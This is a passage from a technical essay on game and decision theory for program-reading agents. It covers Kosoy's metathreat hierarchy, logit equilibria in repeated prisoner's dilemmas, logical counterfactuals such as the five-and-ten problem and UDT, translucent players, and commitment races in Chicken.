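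By my calculation, the difference matters for metathreats too. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and at least two coin flips, the pair of unconditional defectors is a proper equilibrium. Suppose that nearly everyone uses (0, 0), and that the most common mistake involving any cooperation is (0, 2⁻ᵐ). This strategy never returns cooperation, so a player loses by returning its rare cooperation, and (0, 0) does better against it than any other (p, 0). Because few players return cooperation, (0, 2⁻ᵐ) is the way to cooperate by mistake that loses the least payoff, as the argument requires.

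Both players using (1, 2⁻ᵐ) is also a proper equilibrium. The mistake that lowers a player's payoff least there is to defect occasionally without reacting to the other player's defections, and the least forgiving of the tied strategies does best against that mistake. Proper equilibrium therefore allows both the strategy Kosoy wanted and unconditional defection. Thermodynamic equilibrium rules out her strategy and, at these payoffs, unconditional defection too.

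Kosoy also believes that in finite games with several moves, a zero-temperature equilibrium is subgame perfect. The earlier threat game is a counterexample if one applies the formula to the players' complete plans. In that game, a threatener demands 2 and, if the target refuses, can spend 1 to make the target lose 10.

Suppose she makes the demand and he pays. Since he doesn't refuse, she gets the same payoff whether she plans to punish a refusal or let it drop, so she picks each plan half the time. He then loses 5 on average if he refuses and 2 if he pays, so he pays. She gets 2 by making the demand and nothing otherwise, so she makes it. Neither wants to change, and this remains true at small positive temperatures. The threat works in the limit even though she has made no commitment and wouldn't want to punish him if he refused.

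Applying the formula separately at each decision avoids this. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998) develops such a version, which requires a statistical form of good play at each decision. Once the target has refused, punishing him lowers the threatener's payoff by 1, so at low temperatures she almost never does it, and he can safely refuse.

### Repeated games

Kosoy returned to these ideas in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), applying them to a prisoner's dilemma that the players actually repeat. A strategy consists of a first move and a rule that picks each later move based on the opponent's previous one. The rule is much like a level 1 strategy without the coin flips. There are two possible first moves and four possible rules, so each player has eight strategies. One is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move.

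Each round counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is slightly below 1, so a steady payoff of 1 per round adds up to 1/(1 − γ). Two players who always defect are in a Nash equilibrium, as are two who play tit-for-tat. Kosoy argues that only cooperation survives in a logit equilibrium if the temperature is much greater than the payoffs of a single round but much smaller than 1/(1 − γ). The players then barely respond to a loss in a single round but respond strongly to differences that last.

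For example, let γ = 0.9999 and the temperature T = 100, with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against someone who always defects, defecting earns 10,000 in total and tit-for-tat earns 9,999, since it loses only the first round, so a player picks tit-for-tat 99% as often as constant defection. But if half the opponents play tit-for-tat, playing it earns about 20,000 on average, while constant defection earns about 10,002. The player then picks tit-for-tat about e¹⁰⁰ times as often. Constant defection therefore can't be a logit equilibrium, even approximately.

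This argument leaves out two other strategies, among the eight, that also do nearly as well as possible against constant defection. One cooperates once and then always defects, and the other is a suspicious version of tit-for-tat that begins by defecting. When ordinary tit-for-tat meets the suspicious version, they take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 per round. If all four strategies are equally common, tit-for-tat averages 1.875 per round and constant defection averages 1, so Kosoy's argument still works. It also works with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and −1, where tit-for-tat averages 1.25.

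However, it can fail if being exploited is bad enough. By my calculation, with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and −10, players can settle on a mixture of constant defection, cooperating only once, and suspicious tit-for-tat. They defect with each other in almost every round and average about 1. Ordinary tit-for-tat averages −0.5 against this mixture, because it and the suspicious version take turns exploiting each other, which pays an average of −3.5 per round. Tit-for-tat therefore stays extremely rare, and defection survives.

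Players might solve this problem if they could remember more and so stop taking turns. Kosoy's general conjecture allows this. It concerns strategies that a finite-state machine can carry out, meaning a device with a limited number of internal states that changes state as it observes the opponent's moves. She conjectures that in any repeated game, if the machines can have enough states, logit equilibria approach Pareto efficiency under the same conditions on T and γ. If so, players could reach superrational outcomes through fairly ordinary game theory. (A separate proposal, *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, aims for efficient outcomes through a particular kind of learning.)

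### Efficiency and higher levels

Kosoy asked whether metathreat equilibria are always Pareto efficient at high levels, or perhaps even from level 1. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and −1 seems to rule out efficiency from level 1, since mutual defection is still an equilibrium at that level. The question about high levels remains open. She also asked what the equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma look like above level 1, and whether the set of outcomes eventually stops changing as the level increases.

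Defection may be harder to sustain at level 2. Suppose Column's level 2 strategy always answers a level 1 defector with another level 1 defector. If Row only ever uses level 1 defectors, Column's responses to other strategies don't affect Column's payoff. As at level 1, those possible responses are then equally likely. So if Row tries a different strategy, Column will usually answer with a roughly random level 1 strategy, which cooperates about half the time.

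Row can take advantage of this by occasionally using (0, 2⁻ᵐ) instead of (0, 0). She loses almost nothing by doing so, since (0, 2⁻ᵐ) hardly ever cooperates. But Column can see that her strategy is different, and his response raises her average payoff from 1 to 2 at the next step of the Markov chain, when she has usually returned to (0, 0). With payoffs 3, 2, 1 and −1, the equally likely defectors are therefore in equilibrium at level 1 but not at level 2.

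Column could protect himself by defecting whenever he sees (0, 2⁻ᵐ), and he has a reason to if Row uses it often enough. Mutual defection might therefore survive at level 2 with a different mixture of strategies. To settle this, someone would have to calculate how common each such probe and each defence against it would be as the temperature falls, and nobody has published that calculation.

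## Logical counterfactuals and how an agent could act on a metathreat

Kosoy's equilibria describe what players end up doing, but not how a player could work out which metathreat to make. A player who reasons with logical counterfactuals has to ask what would follow if her decision procedure picked a different metathreat. But the procedure is a fixed program with only one output for any given input, and anyone who knows the source code can in principle prove what that output is. Supposing a different output therefore leads to a contradiction, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

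### One program, one output

Using probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The probability of B given A is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of A. If A is "the player cooperates" and she is certain that she won't, both probabilities are zero. The ratio is then undefined, so she can't use it to work out what cooperating would have led to.

Soares and Fallenstein consider leaving the player slightly uncertain about her own choice, but this can mislead her. In their example, an agent is almost sure to take a bad action and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. If it assumes that it takes the best action, it concludes that the rays have damaged it and that it would need an expensive reset. The agent was trying to work out what the action would lead to, but it inferred what could have caused such an unlikely action instead.

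Causal counterfactuals avoid the contradiction by changing the act and ignoring whatever produced it. A logical counterfactual has to change the output of every copy too, while leaving unrelated facts alone, and it is hard to say which facts are unrelated. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an opponent might run the same algorithm written in another programming language, match the player's action only 80% of the time, or rely on a rough model of how the player decides. They know of no general rule for how a change in one program's output should affect the others.

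### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how badly a simple approach can fail. An agent can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and the code of its surroundings, which pay it whatever it takes. It decides as follows:

1. Search for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if the agent takes 10, it gets y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
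2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

If the agent has enough time to search, it always takes 5. This happens even though the rule looks safe, since the agent takes the smaller bill only if it has proved that doing so pays more. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent then finds a proof and takes 5.
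2. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take 10.
4. So if P is provable, it is true, and the agent's axioms are strong enough to prove this.
5. By Löb's theorem, which also makes two FairBots cooperate, P is therefore provable, and the agent takes 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although its conclusion is true. The agent takes 5 because it can prove that taking 10 would pay nothing, which is true only because it takes 5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, and the agent can't learn its mistake from experience because it never takes 10. Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by making 10 the default and 5 the action that follows a proof. If the agent instead acted on whichever comparison it proved first, its choice would depend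 on the order in which it searched for proofs.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two copies of this program play each other, with "defect" in place of "take 5" and "cooperate" in place of "take 10". Let P be "if the program defects, it gets 1, and if the program cooperates, it gets 0". If P is provable, both copies find a proof that gives defecting the higher payoff, and they defect. Each gets 1, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, they defect, although each would get 3 if the program cooperated. The usual argument that a player should cooperate with her copy therefore needs a better kind of "if" than ordinary logic's.

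Searching in a different order avoids this particular mistake. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. In this version, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that taking 5 would yield 10. If it found one, it would take 5 and get 5, making the proved statement false. Sound axioms prove no false statements, so no such proof exists. The agent then finds a proof that taking 10 yields 10, and takes 10. It also cooperates with its copy, because no policy provably yields a payoff of 5 and cooperating provably yields 3.

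This method needs a hypothetical device that can tell whether a proof of any length exists. It also works only when a policy provably leads to a particular outcome, whereas Kosoy's players randomize and care about average payoffs. Replacing the proofs with conditional probabilities brings back the problem of dividing 0 by 0.

The method is also unreliable for judging other programs. Suppose a program always outputs "low", although "high" would be best. One can prove that it never outputs "medium", so one can also prove that if it outputs "medium", the best possible outcome follows. The method may therefore recommend "medium". Garrabrant informally conjectured that proof lengths could identify what would follow from a choice, but *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case where using them leads to the wrong payoff for an action whose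 payoff should be 10.

### The counterfactuals an agent would give itself

Demski (2015) takes a less direct approach in *Logical Counterfactuals Consistent Under Self-Modification*. He asks which kind of counterfactual an agent would adopt if it could rewrite itself, and argues that this kind is correct.

Demski separates two changes such an agent might make. It could start choosing whatever policy looked best in advance, and it could start comparing options by logical counterfactuals. The reason for the first change is easy to see, since the agent would then act as it would have wanted itself to act. Demski argues for the second using bets on the digits of pi.

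An agent called Sandy bets with a predictor called Omega on a digit so far along that neither can guess it better than chance. Omega predicts Sandy's behaviour perfectly before running the long computation that finds the digit. The odds favour Sandy, but nothing forces her to pay if she loses, so Omega offers a bet only if it predicts that she would pay. Suppose she wins 2 if the digit is even and owes 1 if it is odd. She gains 0.5 per bet on average if she would pay, but Omega never offers her a bet if she wouldn't.

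Suppose Sandy has made only the first change. She still pays if she loses a bet on a physical coin, because she judges her policy from before the toss, when she could have won. But she may not pay if she loses a bet on pi. Once Omega proves to her that the digit is odd, she can calculate more accurately what her policy was worth all along, and she no longer counts the case where the digit is even, because it is impossible. Paying now looks like a pure loss, so she refuses. Omega predicts this and doesn't offer the bet. If Sandy had foreseen this, she would have rewritten herself to keep counting the impossible case.

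Demski raises two objections to this argument. The first is that he hasn't said exactly how Sandy decides, so it isn't clear that she would refuse. The second is that Omega already uses some notion of what Sandy would do if she lost, so she may be adopting whatever notion Omega uses.

Demski thinks a more general argument can answer both. An agent that keeps improving its estimate of the best policy as it learns more mathematics will sometimes go back on earlier decisions. It would prefer in advance not to, so it would like to freeze its estimate. But it also needs to use what it learns, so Demski proposes that it treat mathematical discoveries like ordinary observations.

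The agent starts with a probability distribution over sets of statements and over the results of checking them for contradictions. It treats each check as random, so a check might have a 1/4 chance of reporting a contradiction at the first step, 1/8 at the second, and so on, for a total of 1/2. The agent then chooses one policy that covers every possible series of observations and reports. Sandy's policy could include paying if a check rules out an even digit, and she would have no reason to change it after learning that the digit is odd.

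Demski's proposal answers the first objection better than the second. It explains why many kinds of agent would want to judge their policies from a fixed starting point. But the consequences an agent expects from each policy now depend on the distribution it starts with, and Demski admits that random checks are a very rough model of real ones. Two agents could both follow his proposal and still disagree about what would happen if one of them defected. He also didn't write out the formulas and wasn't sure what the agent should do when several policies tie for best.

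### Replies to impossible worlds

In a comment on Demski's post, Kosoy suggested viewing a metathreat the same way, as a policy that gives a reply to each possible "logical universe". The logical universes are the lower-level metathreats the other players might have, and each reply is one of the player's own lower-level metathreats.

The level 1 strategy (1, 1/8) returns cooperation and forgives one defection in eight. If Column's program is deterministic, either "it cooperates" or "it defects" is a contradiction. Row doesn't know which when she chooses her strategy, so the strategy includes a reply to both. If Column cooperates because Row would otherwise have defected, Row's threat works through her reply to a defection that is logically impossible.

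The comparison with Sandy is inexact because the digits of pi don't depend on Sandy's policy, whereas Column's program responds to Row's. Which logical universe is real therefore depends partly on what Row chooses. The two players' policies have to be consistent with each other, and Kosoy uses a Markov chain for this purpose.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

In the causal interpretation of the hierarchy, each player rewrites its own program before the others read it. Players could choose any program in the self-modification game, but here they can choose only programs that predict the others' lower-level strategies and then reply according to one of the functions in Kosoy's hierarchy.

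Kosoy suggests two ways for the programs to make these predictions. One is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, even when those programs consult the same device. The other is an optimal predictor scheme, which estimates answers with limited computing power so well that no method with similar limits can do much better. Causal players with reflective oracles reach Nash equilibria, and Kosoy expects adapting them to reach thermodynamic equilibria to be straightforward.

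The players have to rewrite themselves early enough. Kosoy acknowledges that rewriting can't always save causal reasoners, for example if they only start after a predictor has inspected them. Soares and Fallenstein work through such a case, called retro blackmail. An honest researcher has a copy of an agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he does so only if he is confident that it will pay. The agent can rewrite itself to refuse after he gets the copy but before he decides, and he takes this into account.

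The agent would do better if it were the kind that rewrites itself, since the researcher would then leave it alone. But a causal reasoner thinks that rewriting itself now can't affect a prediction based on the old copy. If the researcher predicts that it will pay, he will release the virus whether or not it rewrites itself, and refusing to pay would cost it $150 million instead of $100 million. So it doesn't rewrite itself. If it is sure that he will predict payment, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

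This is also a problem for Demski's criterion, because the counterfactuals an agent would give itself depend on the ones it starts with. A causal reasoner would rewrite itself to deal with predictions based on its new code, but not with predictions based on an existing copy of its old code.

Similarly, suppose someone is about to copy a causal reasoner and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. The reasoner will rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, it won't, because it treats the copy's decision as separate from its own. Kosoy's players avoid this problem because they read each other's final programs.

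Limiting which programs the players can choose is harder to justify. Kosoy limits them because unrestricted programs can leave players stuck cooperating only half the time. But if Column chooses such a program, Row's best reply is to copy it, whether or not the rules allow it. A causal reasoner therefore has no reason of its own to obey the restriction. Something else, such as the people who build the agents, would have to enforce it and make everyone use the same level.

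### Choosing a metathreat and acting on it

For the logical interpretation, Kosoy describes a decision procedure with two stages, but only for level 1:

1. For each level 1 strategy, the player estimates the payoff she would get if her procedure selected it. She then selects one using logical coin flips, with odds designed to produce a thermodynamic equilibrium.
2. She uses much more computing power to predict her opponent, enough to be certain which strategy he selected in his own first stage. She then replies to his predicted action as her strategy requires.

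A logical coin flip is a calculation whose result the player can't yet predict, like Sandy's digit of pi.

As a small example of the first stage, suppose each player has only two options, the nice strategy (1, 1/8) and the hostile strategy (0, 0), and the temperature is 1/4. If Column is nice 99.7% of the time, Row expects a payoff of about 2.99 from being nice and 1.50 from being hostile. The logit formula then makes her about 400 times as likely to be nice as hostile, so she is also nice 99.7% of the time. Column's calculation is the same, so their expectations about each other are correct.

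At a temperature of 0.02, however, this small game also has an equilibrium in which both players are almost always hostile. The players would need a way to ensure they both calculate the same equilibrium.

The first stage also brings back the original problem. Row's program selects only one strategy, so she has to estimate what would follow if it selected one of the others. Kosoy's *logical counterfactuals using optimal predictor schemes* makes some progress on this. Two predictors might agree when a condition is true but disagree about what would follow when it is false. Kosoy gives conditions under which two optimal predictors also give similar estimates when the condition is false. Row's estimates would then depend less on which good predictor she used. But predictors can agree and still be wrong, so this doesn't rule out an error like the five-and-ten agent's.

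The players' selections also have to be independent. In a thermodynamic equilibrium, a player compares her strategies while holding her opponent's odds fixed. If two identical players used the same digits of pi as their coins, they would always select the same strategy. Row would then compare a payoff of 3 if both are nice with 1 if both are hostile, and she could cooperate by Hofstadter's reasoning without a metathreat. Kosoy's procedure therefore seems to require that the players use different digits, or at least that they can't tell they are using the same ones.

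In the second stage, each player's action depends on a prediction of the other's, so the predictions have to be consistent. With two players, the only consistent predictions are the probabilities that the Markov chain gives. With three players, there may be several consistent sets of predictions, as an earlier example showed.

Row also has to act on the strategy she selected, even though she now knows more. If she is certain that Column will cooperate, she might be tempted to defect, but she needs to stick to her strategy for the same reason that Sandy needs to pay after seeing the proof.

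Kosoy says the procedure is "not entirely natural" because it refers explicitly to the opponent's actions, so the player has to know in advance which part of the world is her opponent. The proof-based version of UDT doesn't need this, because a proof about its payoff can trace the effects of its program wherever they occur. Kosoy hoped her procedure could be a starting point for a more natural theory. The procedure would presumably need another stage to reach level 2, in which the players predict each other's level 2 strategies before settling on level 1 strategies.

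Later work has made progress on related problems. In the repeated games of Kosoy's 2023 research agenda, a player can sometimes learn what a different strategy would lead to by trying it. The proof-searching programs that Duclaux and colleagues formalised in 2026 don't need to work this out, because their programmers have already decided how the programs should respond. Row's first stage is harder because she has to work out for herself what would follow from choosing each response.

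### Changing the source code

Jessica Taylor argues in *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* that the whole problem rests on a mistake. A robot learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later, it wonders what would have happened if it had taken action Y. It imagines A producing Y, which is impossible. Taylor thinks it should instead imagine having different source code, B, and having seen B when it looked. She calls this policy-dependent source code. (Her other alternative is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened.)

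Taylor doesn't discuss the prisoner's dilemma, but her idea can be applied to it. If Row had defected, her code would have been different, and so would something in the history that produced it. If Column is a copy from the same source, his code would probably have been different too. Both would then have defected, so Row should cooperate. If Column's programmer worked separately but wrote a program that reads Row's code, that program would have read her changed code and might have responded differently. If the separately written program doesn't read her code, Column would have done the same thing, so she should defect.

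This also blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem. The agent can still prove that A takes 5, but if it took 10, its code wouldn't be A. A commenter on Taylor's post says the standard solution is the "chicken rule", which makes an agent immediately do the opposite if it proves what it will do, but that this rule fails in another test case, Troll Bridge.

Demski objects that the worlds in which the agent has different code may also differ in irrelevant ways. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between going left, which has always yielded 10, and going right, which yields less. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine being a program that would go right despite this experience, and such programs might exist mainly in unusual worlds. If a tenth of those worlds were very rich, going right could look attractive, and Demski suspects that the agent would keep going right about a tenth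 of the time. Similarly, Row might defect because she imagines that programs that defect tend to have generous opponents.

Taylor replies that it would be even stranger for a program that maximises its payoff to choose the smaller payoff. She agrees that her approach has much in common with evidential decision theory and is far from fully worked out. She thinks its main advantage is that it has a better chance of being worked out, because it doesn't require reasoning about contradictions.

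### Players who might notice

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies players who think that if they changed their strategies, the others might notice and change theirs too. In an example from *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016), someone who decides to defect in the prisoner's dilemma worries that the other player will sense his guilt.

Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate, but thinks that if she switched to defecting, he would notice and defect with probability α. Defecting is then worth 5 − 4α to her, so she should cooperate if α is at least one half. If defecting against a cooperator paid only 3.1 instead of 5, an α of about 5% would be enough.

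She needs a higher α if she is less sure that Column intends to cooperate. If she thinks the probability that he does is β, then α has to be at least (1 + β)/(4β), which is 3/4 when β = 1/2. If β is below one third, she should defect even if he would certainly notice. Capraro and Halpern use beliefs like these to explain many patterns in how people cooperate in experiments with the prisoner's dilemma and several other games.

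This theory allows players to cooperate but doesn't require them to. Halpern and Pass assume that each player would still expect the others to be rational if she switched strategies. This assumption rules out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than another strategy's worst. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can get as much as 3 by cooperating and as little as 1 by defecting, so neither strategy is ruled out.

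This is closely connected to Kosoy's level 1 strategies. If Column uses (1, 1/8), he is 7/8 less likely to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. This has the same effect on Row as α = 7/8, and she gets 1.5 by defecting in both cases. But α describes what Row happens to believe about Column, whereas Column chooses his level 1 strategy and can use it to influence her.

### Perfect predictors

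*Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019) describes translucency as a middle ground between players who decide independently and players who always predict each other correctly. Fourny's method of repeatedly eliminating outcomes applies to the perfect predictors. *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (Fourny, 2018) explains the reasoning behind the method. It assumes that in every possible world, the players are rational and know each other's strategies. Fourny calls this knowledge "outrageously unrealistic", but adds that players only need to believe that they predict each other perfectly.

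These assumptions make it hard to imagine that a player had chosen differently, so Fourny limits the players' logical abilities in the worlds they imagine. Each time a player imagines somebody choosing differently, the players in the imagined world can take one fewer step of reasoning. Eventually they reach a world where anything seems possible.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players at the lowest level can rule out only the two outcomes in which one of them gets 0. At the next level, each player knows that these outcomes are impossible, so she concludes that if she defected, the other would too. She would then get 1 instead of 3, so she cooperates. Fourny conjectures that players can't be rational in every world, know everyone's strategies in every world, and have unlimited logical ability all at once.

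His assumptions are stronger than Halpern and Pass's, and the two theories often, but not always, agree. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) shows that Halpern and Pass's condition also covers superrational play in symmetric games.

Fourny's answer depends only on the order of the payoffs, unlike Kosoy's. With payoffs 3, 2, 1 and −1, mutual defection can survive at level 1 of Kosoy's hierarchy, but Fourny's players cooperate. They also cooperate if defecting against a cooperator gives 9 and the other payoffs are 3, 1 and 0. Each player then gets 3, although each could average 4.5 if they flipped a shared coin to decide who defects. Fourny's theory excludes this option because it covers only pure strategies.

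## What happens when each player tries to commit first

Kosoy's hierarchy puts every player at the same level, while Diffractor's hierarchy, in *Confusions re*, works best when one player is a level above the other. The higher player can often dictate the result. If both try to be the higher player, they can end up in the crash that each expected the other to avoid.

### Acting, reacting and planning ahead

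In both hierarchies, level 0 is an action, and a level 1 strategy picks an action in response to the other player's action. The hierarchies differ from level 2 up. Diffractor's level n+2 strategies take the other player's level n+1 strategy as input and return one of the player's own level n strategies, so a level 2 strategy returns an action. Kosoy's level 2 strategies return a level 1 strategy instead.

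Here are the first five levels for Row in Chicken:

| Level | What Row reads | What Row chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, acting | Nothing | An action | Go straight |
| 1, reacting | Column's action | An action | Swerve if he goes straight, and go straight if he swerves |
| 2, planning ahead | How he reacts | An action | Go straight if he would react by swerving |
| 3, setting incentives | How he plans ahead | A way of reacting | Go straight whatever he does, if that would make him swerve |
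| 4, refusing incentives | How he sets incentives | A way of planning ahead | Go straight however he would react |

Suppose Column plans ahead. If Row only reacted to his choice, he would go straight, because she would swerve. So Row puts a rock on her accelerator before he decides, which means she will go straight whatever he does. Column then gets 0 by going straight and 1 by swerving, so he swerves.

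If Column is at level 3, he is the one who considers putting a rock on his accelerator. Row can beat him from level 4 by planning to go straight even if he does. He reads her plan, sees that the rock would only cause a crash, and swerves. From level 2 up, the higher-level player gets 5 and the lower-level player gets 1.

Diffractor also considers a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can set off a nuclear weapon, by far the worst outcome for both. Suppose a launch by either player gives both −100.

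- Players who only act or react defect, and each gets 1.
- If Column plans ahead and sees that Row will match his action, he cooperates, and each gets 3.
- If Row sets incentives for a Column who plans ahead, she can threaten to launch if he defects, and still defect herself if he cooperates. He gets −100 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so he cooperates and she gets 5.
- If Column is at level 4, he can plan to cooperate only if Row will cooperate in return, and to defect otherwise, even if she would launch. Row reads this plan from level 3. Her threat would now get her −100 and matching him gets her 3, so she matches him.

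Diffractor finds it remarkable that people reach the fourth level quite naturally, when they decide to ignore threats so that nobody has a reason to make them. The same reasoning protects a single target from blackmail, and it has the same weakness, because it assumes that the target is a level above the threatener. A threatener at level 5 could commit to making the threat whatever the target planned.

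### What the higher player can get

When one player is exactly one level above the other, their strategies always determine a pair of actions. If Row is at level 3 and Column at level 2, her strategy takes his as input and returns a way of reacting to his action. His strategy takes that way of reacting as input and returns his action. Her way of reacting then takes his action as input and returns hers.

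*My take on higher-order game theory* (Nisan, 2021) describes the same steps as orders of reasoning and gives an example in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Row, a third-order player, commits to cooperating with 51% of the probability that Column does. In Kosoy's notation, this is the level 1 strategy (0.51, 0). Column, a second-order player, reads the commitment and decides how often to cooperate.

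With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, Column's best reply is to always cooperate. Row then cooperates 51% of the time and gets 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 5 = 3.98, while Column gets 0.51 × 3 = 1.53. The result is Pareto efficient but very unequal. Column accepts it because he would get only 1 by always defecting.

To see where the 51% comes from, let Row cooperate with probability x = cy, where y is Column's probability of cooperating. Column's expected payoff is

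1 + 4x − y − xy = 1 + (4c − 1)y − cy².

As y increases, this changes at the rate 4c − 1 − 2cy. Column should go all the way to y = 1 only if the rate is still at least zero there. At y = 1 the rate is 2c − 1, so c must be at least one half.

The same threshold follows from comparing Column's gains and losses when he already cooperates nearly all the time. For each unit increase in his probability of cooperating, he loses 2 if Row cooperates and 1 if she defects, or 1 + c on average. In return, Row's probability of cooperating rises by c, so he gains 3c. The gain offsets the loss when 3c is at least 1 + c.

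Any share above one third would make full cooperation better for Column than full defection, but he can also cooperate only some of the time. If Row offers 40%, he cooperates 75% of the time, and she gets about 3.48. At these payoffs, exactly 50% would be enough for full cooperation and would give her 4, so Nisan's extra percentage point only makes Column's choice a little clearer.

Row can take even more with a rule that isn't proportional. Suppose her probability of cooperating is 0.34 times the square of Column's. If he cooperates half the time, she cooperates less than 9% of the time, so his best reply is again to cooperate fully. He then gets 1.02 and Row gets 4.32, which is almost the 4⅓ that a copy-matching program could extract by punishing every departure.

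### Two players at the same level

If each player commits to cooperating with 51% of the other's probability of cooperating, then their probabilities x and y satisfy x = 0.51y and y = 0.51x, so both are 0. Each commitment works well against a player who adapts to it, but together they produce mutual defection.

When two level 1 players in Chicken both give best responses, the consistent outcomes are the game's three Nash equilibria, and the players' strategies don't determine which one occurs. When two level 2 players meet, each one's strategy requires the opponent's level 1 strategy as input, but neither player has one.

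Diffractor considers giving each player strategies at two neighbouring levels, but then there are two ways to work out what the players do. Suppose each driver has a level 1 strategy of giving the best response and a level 2 strategy of planning ahead. If Row plans around Column's best response, she goes straight and he swerves. The reverse happens if Column plans around hers. If both act on their plans, they crash.

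Trying to reach a higher level than the other player doesn't help either. If both players use the rule "find out which level the other is on and go one higher", neither ever finishes choosing a level.

With three players, even putting one player a level above the others isn't enough, because once that player has read the other two and chosen a strategy, those two are still in a game with each other at the same level.

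Kosoy's hierarchy avoids these problems because each strategy reads and returns strategies of the same level. Players at the same level therefore always have something to read, and her Markov chain determines what happens. For example, suppose both drivers in Chicken have a level 1 strategy close to the best response. Each always goes straight if the other swerves, and swerves seven times in eight if the other goes straight. By the formula for two players, each goes straight with probability 8/15. They crash 28% of the time and get about 2.15 each on average.

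This is a definite result, but the hierarchy doesn't prevent crashes. It also allows two drivers who go straight whatever happens, and they crash every time. Whether players would choose such strategies depends on the equilibria of the game between strategies, and Diffractor notes that "fairly little is known" about the hierarchy.

Even bullying in Chicken may not be stable. If Row always goes straight and Column always swerves, neither can gain by changing strategy at level 1. But because Column never goes straight, Row does equally well with strategies that would swerve if he went straight. If all these strategies were equally common, as they tend to become in a thermodynamic equilibrium at low temperature, Row would swerve about half the time against a driver who always went straight. Column could then average 2.5 by going straight, compared with 1 for swerving. A different mixture of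 Row's strategies might still deter him, just as a different mixture might sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Nisan also analyzes games between players of equal order by finding consistent beliefs for them to hold about each other. More than one set of beliefs may be consistent, so Nisan uses the one that is worst for the player, which gives only a lower bound on the payoff. Nisan's summary lists a Pareto-efficient outcome for two second-order players. However, the obvious second-order player, which always gives a best response, reaches only a Nash equilibrium against a copy of itself, and Nisan left the construction of a better second-order player for a later post. Nisan says that Chicken becomes a commitment race beyond the second order.

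### The most uninformed decision

Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that updateless decision theory (UDT) works well against players who respond to what they learn, but helps little against other UDT players.

A UDT player follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything. In Chicken, that policy could be to go straight or to never give in to bullies, and an opponent who reads it will adapt to it. Demski describes her as deciding "before" her opponent, meaning that the opponent's decision takes hers into account, regardless of which decision comes first in time.

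Two UDT players can't both decide before each other. Demski compares them to people who try to coordinate by writing their decisions on slips of paper without peeking. Players who don't use UDT may also have to decide at the same time, but they can use their experience of how opponents behave. A UDT player chooses her policy as if she didn't have that experience.

Each player wants to choose a policy as early as possible, since an early policy can always include waiting to decide. But she would also like to know how the other player will respond. Finding out takes time, and it may lead her to adapt to the other player when she wanted the other player to adapt to her. Demski concludes that two such players are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

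Each player has to choose a more complicated kind of strategy to get above the other, but committing first requires choosing sooner and being easy to predict. Diffractor's hierarchy illustrates the difficulty. With two actions and no randomising, a player has 2 strategies at level 0, 4 at level 1, 16 at level 2 and about 4.3 billion at level 3. The number at level 4 has more than five billion digits.

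Moving the decision earlier does not make it easier to coordinate either. Suppose each driver in Chicken can either commit to going straight or wait and respond to what the other has done. If only one commits, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both commit, they crash and get 0. If both wait, suppose they both swerve and get 3 each. These are exactly the payoffs of Chicken, so the drivers face the same problem as before. If each thinks the other is equally likely to commit or wait, committing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and waiting has one of 2, so both commit and crash.

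The players might avoid this if they started from the same beliefs and knew it. Demski points out that a single UDT player can coordinate with herself because all her decisions come from one set of starting beliefs. Different people often agree about the world because they have learned similar things about it. If they ignore everything they have learned, they lose the main reason to expect agreement.

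Demski suspects that players need to learn in order to reach the same equilibrium. Most accounts of how they reach it involve repeated play, real or imagined. But repeated games have a folk theorem like the one for program games, so learning players can end up in very bad equilibria too. And if players learn to play a single game by imagining it repeated, it is hard to explain why they wouldn't also use the repetition to reward and punish each other.

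Demski even sees a kind of learning in FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Logicians can work out what two such programs do by a calculation that resembles a series of rounds. In each round, a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round. FairBot therefore cooperates until the other program defects, then defects forever, a strategy game theorists call "grim trigger". Demski offers the comparison as an intuition, which is weaker than an argument that learning is necessary. The programs only search for proofs, and the rounds are part of the method for predicting what they do.

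### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, extends the worry to anyone who chooses actions entirely by their expected consequences and doesn't care how the available options came about. Such a player will threaten others when doing so is beneficial, and will give in to credible threats when refusing would be worse. Two such players can each gain by committing before the other does.

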